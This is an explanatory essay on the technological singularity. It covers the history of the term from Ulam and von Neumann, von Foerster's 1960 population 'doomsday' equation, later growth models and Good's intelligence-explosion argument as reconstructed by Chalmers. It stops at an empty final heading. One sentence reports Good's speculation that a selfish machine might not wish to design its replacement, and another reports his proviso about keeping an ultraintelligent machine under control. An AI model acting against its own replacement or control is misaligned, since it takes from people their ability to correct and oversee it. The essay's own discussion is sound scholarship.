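# The technological singularity: origins, definitions, and comparison with the start of the Holocene

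## What a singularity is, and how the word came to technology

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history caused by accelerating technology, in most versions through machines more intelligent than people. Writers have used the word for at least five things: a date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value, a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, a point past which nobody can predict the future, the outcome of long exponential trends, and a jump in the growth rate of the world economy. For decades, mostly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists discussed the idea. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, both said that the singularity had arrived.

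In all of these uses, a singularity is a supposed break in history, and its size is hard to judge without an earlier break for comparison. The start of the Holocene, the current geological epoch, is one that geologists have defined and dated under written rules. It began about 11,700 years before 2000, as the last ice age gave way to the present warm climate. In 2024 geologists refused to recognise a further epoch, the Anthropocene, for the time of human domination of the planet. What does someone who announces a singularity claim has happened, and would it be a change of the same order as the one that began the Holocene?

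### Singularities in mathematics and physics

The function 1/x shows the original meaning of "singularity". It equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. Mathematicians call zero a singularity of the function, meaning a point where the function has no value or is not smooth, even though it is defined and smooth at all the points nearby.

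Physicists encounter singularities when they apply a theory beyond the conditions in which it works. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole. Most physicists conclude that the theory stops working somewhere short of the centre, and that describing what lies further in requires a theory that nobody yet has, rather than that the density is infinite.

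A black hole's event horizon is the surface around the central singularity from inside which nothing, including light, can escape. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it lies about three kilometres from the centre. General relativity still works well at the horizon, and an astronaut who fell into a large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it, but an observer outside cannot see past it. Writers on technology often confuse the horizon with the singularity. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the modern use of "singularity", compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the centre of a black hole, but the property he meant, that nobody on this side can see what lies beyond, belongs to the horizon.

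### Growth that reaches infinity, and growth that does not

A quantity grows exponentially if its doubling time stays the same. If it starts at 1 and doubles every 100 years, it reaches 2 after one century, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. After ten thousand years it is a 31-digit number, but it is still finite, because exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + … approaches 200 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years.

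| Doublings so far | Size | Years elapsed, doubling time fixed at 100 | Years elapsed, doubling time halving each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 | 199.9998 |

In the last row of the hyperbolic case, about 100 minutes of the 200 years remain. The curve is 200/(200 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. This is 1/x again, with x as the fraction of the 200 years remaining. An exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, while this hyperbolic one grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size.

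The date at which a hyperbolic formula gives an infinite value is its finite-time singularity. It is a fact about the formula. There cannot be infinitely many people or infinitely much coal, so the real quantity has to leave the curve before the date arrives. (The best-known example, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, reaches infinity in November 2026.)

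Writers on the subject often use the term loosely. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the historical assumptions behind AI forecasts, explains the singularity as the point where exponential technological progress approaches something like a vertical limit, but an exponential curve has no vertical limit. Altman, in the same July remarks, placed the moment on "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. That is a fair description of an exponential curve, but such a curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

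"Break" and "discontinuity" need the same care, because people use them to mean three different things. One is a jump in value, such as the rise in a country's population on the day it annexes a province. Another is a break in trend, which changes how fast a quantity grows without changing its value at that moment, as when the interest rate on a savings account goes from 2 to 10 per cent. The third is a lasting change of state, which may be slow, as when a lake silts up over centuries and becomes a meadow. The hyperbolic curve in the table has neither a jump nor a break in trend before its final date. Somebody alive in year 190 would see far faster growth than any ancestor saw, but could not point to a year in which anything broke, because the same rule has held since the start.

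### One sentence in an obituary

The word "singularity" came to technology through Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who had done much to create game theory and the electronic computer. Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, aged 53. Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, had been his friend for twenty-five years and wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) for the American Mathematical Society. In it he recalled a conversation with him about the quickening pace of technology and "changes in the mode of human life", which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

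That single sentence is the whole passage, and in it Ulam summarises a conversation in his own words. He does not date the conversation or say which of the two men brought up a singularity. In the sentence just before, he quotes von Neumann directly on whether people will go on caring about mathematics. Von Neumann feared that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, saying that humanity's interests might change and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". In the singularity sentence, Ulam mentions technology and the way people live but not thinking machines, although a few pages later he describes von Neumann's work on computers and automata at some length. Vinge's version, by contrast, centres on what he calls in *Technological Singularity* "an intellectual runaway".

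Later sources have distorted the sentence. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, presents it as something von Neumann said. Fisher and Severini do the same, but qualify the attribution with "is said to". Both versions replace the words about the mode of human life with an ellipsis, so the remark appears to be only about technology. EBSCO's reference article *Technological singularity* states that von Neumann used the term in 1958, but he died in 1957.

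"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, and both men would have known it. The function 1/z has a pole at zero, meaning that its size goes to infinity as z approaches zero from any direction. Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no single limit, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/z), which has an essential singularity at zero. At z = 0.1 it is about 22,000, at z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005, and along the imaginary axis its size stays at exactly 1 while its value circles faster and faster as z nears zero. Émile Picard proved that in any region around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. Applied to history, the term would mean that the approach to the singularity gives no clue to where events are heading,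 which is a stranger claim than unlimited growth.

There is a little evidence that Ulam had this branch of mathematics in mind. On the next page he says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Singularities can obstruct this. Ulam also revised the phrase, which was "analytic prolongation" in the draft he sent on 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958). Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word", and the singularity sentence is the same in draft and in print. But "essential" can also simply mean "fundamental", Ulam did not explain it, and nothing shows that he or von Neumann intended the technical sense.

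Von Neumann is often credited with a second definition, that the singularity is the moment beyond which technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Danaylov called this von Neumann's "alleged" definition and gave no source. On the same website, Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* calls it his "own working definition", and IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* repeats the attribution in nearly the same words. The line appears neither in Ulam's account of the conversation nor in the essay on technology that von Neumann published in his lifetime. It reads like a later paraphrase of Ulam, and until a source turns up it should not count as evidence of what von Neumann thought.

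### What von Neumann wrote himself

Von Neumann (1955) published *Can We Survive Technology?* in *Fortune* magazine in June of that year, while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He observed that faster machines had mostly let people operate over a larger area in the same time, rather than do things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set most time scales. Industrial societies had therefore absorbed each acceleration for a century and a half by spreading outward, and now they were "running out of room", because the effects of technology had reached the size of the Earth. He expected the resulting crisis to develop between 1955 and 1980 well beyond any earlier pattern, and thought nobody could say how it would end.

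Von Neumann's essay partly matches Ulam's sentence. He describes acceleration, and he writes that the political and social changes that follow technical ones are not "a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them are wrong. But the crisis he describes comes from the finite surface of the planet, and he describes no quantity heading for infinity. He treats computers as tools. The machines he describes have up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and do scientific calculations and large-scale accounting, and he expects them to move into planning and the control of factories. In a separate piece on atomic defence, he estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown a thousandfold in ten years, but he did not infer a singularity from this exponential growth.

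The essay also ends more calmly than the sentence in the obituary. Von Neumann wrote that humanity had gone through similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". Perhaps he was gloomier in private, or perhaps later readers have given too little weight to Ulam's "as we know them". Either way, the published text gives little support to the idea of a point at which human history stops making sense.

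One part of von Neumann's essay bears directly on the comparison with the Holocene. He thought that people would be able to intervene in the climate within a few decades, for instance by spreading dark material over ice fields so that they would absorb sunlight and melt. He estimated that the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present, and wrote that making "a new ice age in order to annoy others" would be possible, if not rational. So he was already comparing the effects of technology with the kind of change that separates geological epochs. His forecasts deserve some caution, however. In the same essay he supposed that energy might be free in a few decades, like air. Ulam admired his friend's predictions about the Second World War, but recorded that von Neumann's fear of another calamity right after it proved wrong, and suspected him of relying too much on game theory.

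### Earlier writers

Parts of the idea are older than the word. In the 1790s the French mathematician Condorcet expected knowledge and education to improve human faculties without a fixed limit, and Mahendra Prasad has argued in *AI Magazine* that this was the first model of an intelligence explosion. However, Condorcet was writing about human minds, and the progress he described did not lead up to a break. In 1847 R. Thornton, the editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, raised the idea of a self-improving machine in a complaint about calculators in schools. Danaylov reports that Thornton wondered in passing whether such machines might one day "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects".

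Samuel Butler took the thought further in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which describes machines as creatures "of the last five minutes" compared with animals and plants. Butler saw how much faster machines evolve and imagined them supplanting people, but he named no point at which the difference in speed becomes a rupture. Alan Turing borrowed from Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme in about 1951. He said that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control as they do in *Erewhon*. Turing did not argue that such machines would design still better ones, an argument I. J. Good published in 1965.

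The American historian Henry Adams arrived at the idea through acceleration, without thinking machines. According to Fisher and Severini, in 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal output doubled. He later extended the law to thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But coal output that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity. To predict infinite growth by a particular date, Adams needed evidence of something whose doubling time had actually shrunk as it grew.

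## An equation that reached infinity in November 2026

By 1960 there was evidence of that kind for world population. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics (the study of systems that regulate themselves), collected estimates with two of his students and looked for a curve that fitted them. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) found a hyperbola that reached infinity late in 2026. The paper's full title gave the day as Friday, 13 November. They called the date "doomsday" and, once, a "singularity", which it is in the mathematical sense. They did not cite Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and were not writing about thinking machines.

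### From cooperation to infinity

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the growth rate per fly falls as the number of flies rises, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that the opposite happens with people, and used game theory to explain why. Animals that cannot communicate play against one another, but people can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species acts as one player whose only opponent is nature. If a bigger coalition plays better, each additional person makes life a little safer for everyone else, and the growth rate rises with the population.

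Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. The assumption is

a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants that the data must supply. Since the population changes by aN each year,

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by the power of N and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

in which the constant of integration has become a date, t₀. Solving for N gives the doomsday equation:

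N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

At t = t₀ the denominator is zero. Before then, the growth rate at any moment is k divided by the years remaining, so with k = 1 it is 1 per cent a century before the end and 10 per cent a decade before. The doubling time is a fixed fraction of the years remaining, and for k = 1 that fraction is a half. (The paper prints 0.445 for the fraction. Its own formula, with the value of k that it reports, gives 0.50.)

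### The fit

Von Foerster and colleagues had 24 estimates of world population, covering about two thousand years. A least-squares fit, which chooses the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, gave these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, plus or minus 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The typical error was about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left before late 2026 gives roughly the number of people alive.

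The exact date, Friday 13 November, was a joke. The estimate has a margin of five and a half years either way, which is too wide to determine the year, let alone the day. The decimal .87 of a year falls on 13 or 14 November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

In a test by hindsight, von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But none of the three had a count of the world's population, so the test relies on later scholars' reconstructions. The formula also fails when extended into the past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, as the paper points out.

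### How seriously he meant it

TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, but used the equation to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate must run into trouble. The paper supports that reading. It mocks the pessimists who expected famine, because technology had always managed to feed the growing population, and concludes that our great-great-grandchildren will instead be "squeezed to death". It then proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold the population constant, and calculates that this would require cutting the 1960 birth rate by about half.

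In public, however, von Foerster never admitted to joking. *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961, and Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* notes that the demographer Ansley Coale wrote one of them. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Von Foerster and his students defended both the mathematics and the conclusion in their replies. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern, who has been through von Foerster's papers, tells how von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter, learned at the last minute that its writer had been joking too, and had to revise it in a hurry.

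In April 1962 the three published another paper in *Science*, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*. A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, whereas a forecast claims that it will continue. The distinction is a fair defence of part of the 1960 paper, whose subtitle said that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". But the paper also claimed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, which is a forecast.

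### Where the population left the curve

The table compares the formula's values with the United Nations' estimates. The last column gives the growth rate the formula implies for each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
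| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For thirty years the real population was above the formula's curve. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby wrote to *Science* in 1987 under the title *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' projections. SciTechDaily says the population fell below the curve in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, still has the population ahead in 1994, and the UN figures also put it slightly ahead that year.

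This record makes the formula look more accurate than it was, because the growth rate had departed from the trend long before the totals showed it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to an ABC News report cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026). The formula gives only about 1.6 per cent for that year and does not reach 2.3 per cent until late 1983. Population therefore grew faster than the formula predicted for a while, and the lead it built up hid the later slowdown for three decades. In the terms of the previous section, this was a break in trend with no jump in value.

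The growth rate stopped rising because the earlier acceleration had come from falling death rates, rather than from women having more and more children. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease had kept more children alive, and a death rate can only fall so far. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, makes the same point in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, and adds that biology limits the number of children a woman can have. The highest national birth rates on record are a little over 50 births per thousand people a year, so even if nobody died, the population could grow by only about 5 per cent annually. On a rough calculation, the formula requires faster growth than that from about 2007 onwards,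 so it was bound to fail some twenty years before its singularity, whatever people decided about families.

People decided to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is almost exactly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues recommended, though no world authority installed a "peoplo-stat" to control the population. Ediev attributes the fall to a built-in regulator, since surveys almost everywhere find that people want about two children. Some governments did use force, notably China and India, but Spears thinks that births would probably have fallen without it. Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026* (2026) compares the old curve with the UN's 2024 projection, in which the population rises to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declines.

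The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna had announced a doomsday conference for the day itself, on the sense and nonsense of such predictions. *Science* had returned to the subject in October with an essay by Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic phase as a universal law, and he does not fault the mathematics. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his example of an observer in 200 BCE who, by extending Neolithic trends, would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000. That example is hard to reconcile with the claim about Charlemagne, since it means that growth had slowed at least once before.

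Birchenall ends with a doomsday of his own. If the whole world shrank at Japan's present rate of 0.77 per cent a year, he writes, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (A steady decline at that rate would in fact leave about two million people alive in 3108, so the joke needs a harsher rule than the one that the press has quoted.)

### From people to ideas

Von Foerster's idea of coalitions was loose, and the economist Michael Kremer turned it into a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer started from the fact that any number of people can use an invention without wearing it out. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces new technology twice as fast, and everyone benefits from all of it.

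Kremer then added Thomas Malthus's assumption that whenever food per head rises above subsistence, the population grows until the surplus is gone, so better technology increases the population rather than income per head. Since the population grows in step with technology, and technology improves at a rate proportional to the population, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1, close to the fitted value of 0.990. Kremer also allowed for families to have fewer children once incomes are high enough, so his model can depart from the hyperbola in the twentieth century, as the actual population did, instead of reaching infinity.

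Kremer's best evidence comes from populations that were isolated when the last ice age ended, around the start of the Holocene. Rising seas flooded the land bridges and separated the people of the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island off the Tasmanian coast. If larger populations invent more, the largest group should have been the most technologically advanced when Europeans renewed contact after 1500, and the smallest the least. Kremer found that order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out entirely. Five cases are few, and the regions differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals available to domesticate. Still, the test does not depend on the shape of a curve or on estimates of how many people lived in a given century, and Ediev also thinks the old hyperbola may have captured a real feedback between population size and knowledge.

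In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman modelled economic output instead of population. He fitted his model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, since 10,000 BCE. As in the doomsday equation, growth speeds up as the total rises, but Roodman's model is stochastic. It includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible dates instead of one. Output in the model still reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047.

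Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, just as von Foerster had not believed population would. He took the result as a sign that something was missing from the model, and when he added natural resources that production can use up, the modeled economy could collapse as well as explode. Growth in world output has also slowed since the 1960s, whereas a model of this kind predicts that it would speed up. Random shocks can account for a few slow decades, but allowing for them also makes the model harder to refute than the doomsday equation was.

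### What the ancient figures can support

Both fits depend on figures for periods when nobody was keeping count. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected that most estimates of population and output before modern times are closer to guesses than to measurements, and are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a series of exponentials. In the second picture, which the economist Robin Hanson calls a series of growth modes, growth runs at a roughly steady rate for thousands of years, jumps with farming, and jumps again with industry. The two pictures look much alike on a chart with few reliable points, but only the hyperbola implies a definite date, because it is hard to predict a third jump from two earlier ones.

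How well the doomsday equation fits antiquity depends heavily on the early population estimates. For the year 1 it gives about 95 million people, whereas later estimates run from about 170 million to more than 300 million. The 7 per cent error applies to the 24 figures that von Foerster and colleagues used, and starting from the later estimates would give a worse fit to antiquity. Ediev praises the formula's agreement with the data only from about 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century. Growth did accelerate over that period, but a single transition to industry would also have produced that acceleration.

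The most ambitious fits go back billions of years. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) took two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation, one by the physicist Theodore Modis, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had used in a book on the singularity, and one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. For each event, he divided one by the number of years until the next event to get a rate of turning points per year. The formula 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year, accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the rates from Modis's list. Panov's list gives nearly the same curve, with its singularity in 2027. Both curves give roughly one turning point per millennium two thousand years before the singularity and one per century two hundred years before it.

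Korotayev was struck by the agreement because the two men worked independently, used sources that did not overlap, and chose rather different events. But the agreement could come from how they spaced those events. Near the recent end, Modis's list has agriculture 11,000 years ago, writing and the first large civilisations 4,907 years ago, and Greek democracy and the Buddha 2,437 years ago, each about half as old as the one before. Any list with that spacing yields a hyperbola with a numerator of 2 and a singularity close to the date the list was drawn up. People who write histories of everything tend to space events this way because they know more about recent times and care more about them. Two authors with that habit would get matching curves even if nothing had accelerated. The habit may not explain the whole result, but the closeness of the fit cannot rule it out.

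Korotayev sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around 2027 or 2029. He thinks it more likely that the date marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change declines over the long term. World population followed a very similar equation, and its growth has already slowed in this way. Because the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, the formula must fail by then, but it doesn't show what will replace it. A plateau, a collapse, and steady growth at a high rate are all compatible with the curve.

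Birchenall extends his warning to forecasts about AI, arguing that present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth. In Kremer's account of population growth, extra output led to more people, some of whom made inventions. This stopped once richer families chose to have fewer children. Machines that could do research would restore the link between output and invention, since money can buy more machines, and models of self-improving AI start from that possibility.

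## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, was describing ultraintelligent machines by the end of 1958. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design one better still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The passage that later writers quote comes from his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which he drafted in April 1963 and which most of them date to 1965.

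### Good's argument

The idea first appears in a lecture at IBM, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good wrote that once people had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size, in which case the time between having no very good machine and having a great many would be very short. He therefore welcomed the crude simulations of intelligence already running on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

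Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he outlined how this might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" to describe a development far faster than any science had ever seen.

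The 1965 version is shorter and more abstract:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
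5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote the passage often leave out its demanding proviso, that the machine itself would have to tell people how to control it. Yet the paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, so Good evidently thought it was also dangerous to do without one.

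He also answered a practical objection from the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains much more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be a waste of money. But he thought that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

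Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, and in 1962 he guessed 1978. In the 1965 paper he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

Good's argument is harder to dismiss than the dates. Given the definition, the second and third steps hold, and the third implies that the machine can design one better than itself, because people designed it and it can design better machines than people can. The fourth step is the weak point, because Good's premises allow the gains to level off as readily as they allow an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the percentage gain then halves with each new machine. Every machine would surpass the one before it, but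 none would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first.

Good had considered some ways the process could stop. In 1962 he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, in which case he hoped specially bred men and women could bring about the explosion. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

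### How the explosion became a singularity

Good did not call the intelligence explosion a singularity; Vinge connected the two ideas. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the modern term to an opinion article that Vinge published in 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and then Good's passage. He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge himself "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Many later writers use the two terms interchangeably. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at an AI safety research institute, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events.

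Between Good's work and Vinge's essay, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an "infinity point" in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). This was a finite-time singularity in machine capability, closer to the mathematical sense of the term. Chalmers calls the argument for it a speed explosion. It starts from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years with human engineers doing the design work. If machines as capable as those engineers took over, their speed would double after two years, and they would do the next two years' worth of work in one. Each later doubling would take half as long as the one before, so growth would be hyperbolic and reach the infinity point four years after the machines took over.

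The machines in this argument only need to become faster, not more intelligent, so a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion. The reverse is also possible. Chalmers also considers the two together. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but concludes that both might approach whatever limits physics sets, and human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

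Solomonoff's conclusion depends on the whole design cycle speeding up. Suppose the original two years consist of one year of thinking and one year of building and testing, and only the thinking gets faster. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. Growth settles into an ordinary exponential, with a doubling time of about one year instead of two, and there is no infinity point.

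### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, rewrote Good's argument so that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The last is his term for superintelligence. His three premises are:

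1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is much more cautious than Good's. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as war, a shortage of resources, a ban or lack of interest.

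For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. His case for the second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because only some methods are easy to extend. Perfecting a copy of a human brain, for instance, would only reproduce human intelligence. If people reach AI through machine learning, though, he expects them to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards and so reach AI+.

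The third premise is Good's explosion, and Chalmers points out that it depends on an assumption Good left out. He calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. If the gain starts at 10 per cent but halves with each generation, intelligence levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level. The thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

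Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is a comparison between people. He suggests that Turing was only slightly more able than an average human, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing important. The example shows that a small difference in ability can matter a great deal at one moment in one field. It is much weaker evidence about a long chain of designers, each starting where the last one ran out of ideas. In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article and said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

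He was less worried about it. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people, or the machines, would choose not to go on. In 2010 he also said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave better than even odds that it would arrive before 2100.

### The exponent that decides the outcome

A single equation shows how much depends on proportionality. Let I stand for the capability of the systems that do AI research, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

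dI/dt = cI^r

Here c sets the initial speed of growth, and r measures the returns, or how strongly the growth of capability depends on its present level. With c = 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of r.

| Years elapsed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 40 | 9 | 55 | no value |

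At r = 0.5, capability keeps rising forever, but its growth rate halves to 5 per cent a year by year 20 and keeps falling. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Any value above 1 gives hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity, which occurs at exactly year 20 when r = 1.5. The doomsday equation for world population is the same equation with r very close to 2.

In AI research, r is the sum of two quantities, a and b. The first, a, describes how much more research gets done when the researchers become more capable. If doubling their capability doubles research output, a is 1. The second, b, describes how the improvement from a fixed amount of research changes as the field advances. If the percentage improvement stays the same, b is 1, but b falls as the easy ideas run out. In Solomonoff's argument, both are 1, so r is 2.

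Limits on compute (processing power) and experiment time lower a. AI researchers test ideas largely by training models, which takes chips and days or weeks of running time, however clever the researcher. Take b to be 0.5. If research output depended only on thinking, a would be 1 and r would be 1.5, the explosive case in the table. If waiting for experiments meant that doubling capability raised research output by only 41 per cent, a would be 0.5 and r would be 1. If output depended only on experiments, a would be 0 and r would be 0.5. The same machines, with the same supply of ideas, could therefore produce any of the table's three columns, depending on how much of the work they can do without waiting for experiments.

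It would be hard to tell from early data which column described the world. After twenty years, capability would stand at 6.2 with r = 0.9 and at 9.3 with r = 1.1, although only the second curve ever reaches infinity, in year 100. A modest change in c could hide the difference. An assistant that gave every researcher a one-time doubling in productivity would double c and leave r unchanged, and for some years the result might look like the beginning of an explosion.

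There is also no reason for r to stay constant. It might be above 1 while there are many easy improvements left to find, then drop below 1 near some physical limit. An explosion would then occur but be finite, and the equation cannot be used to calculate its size.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

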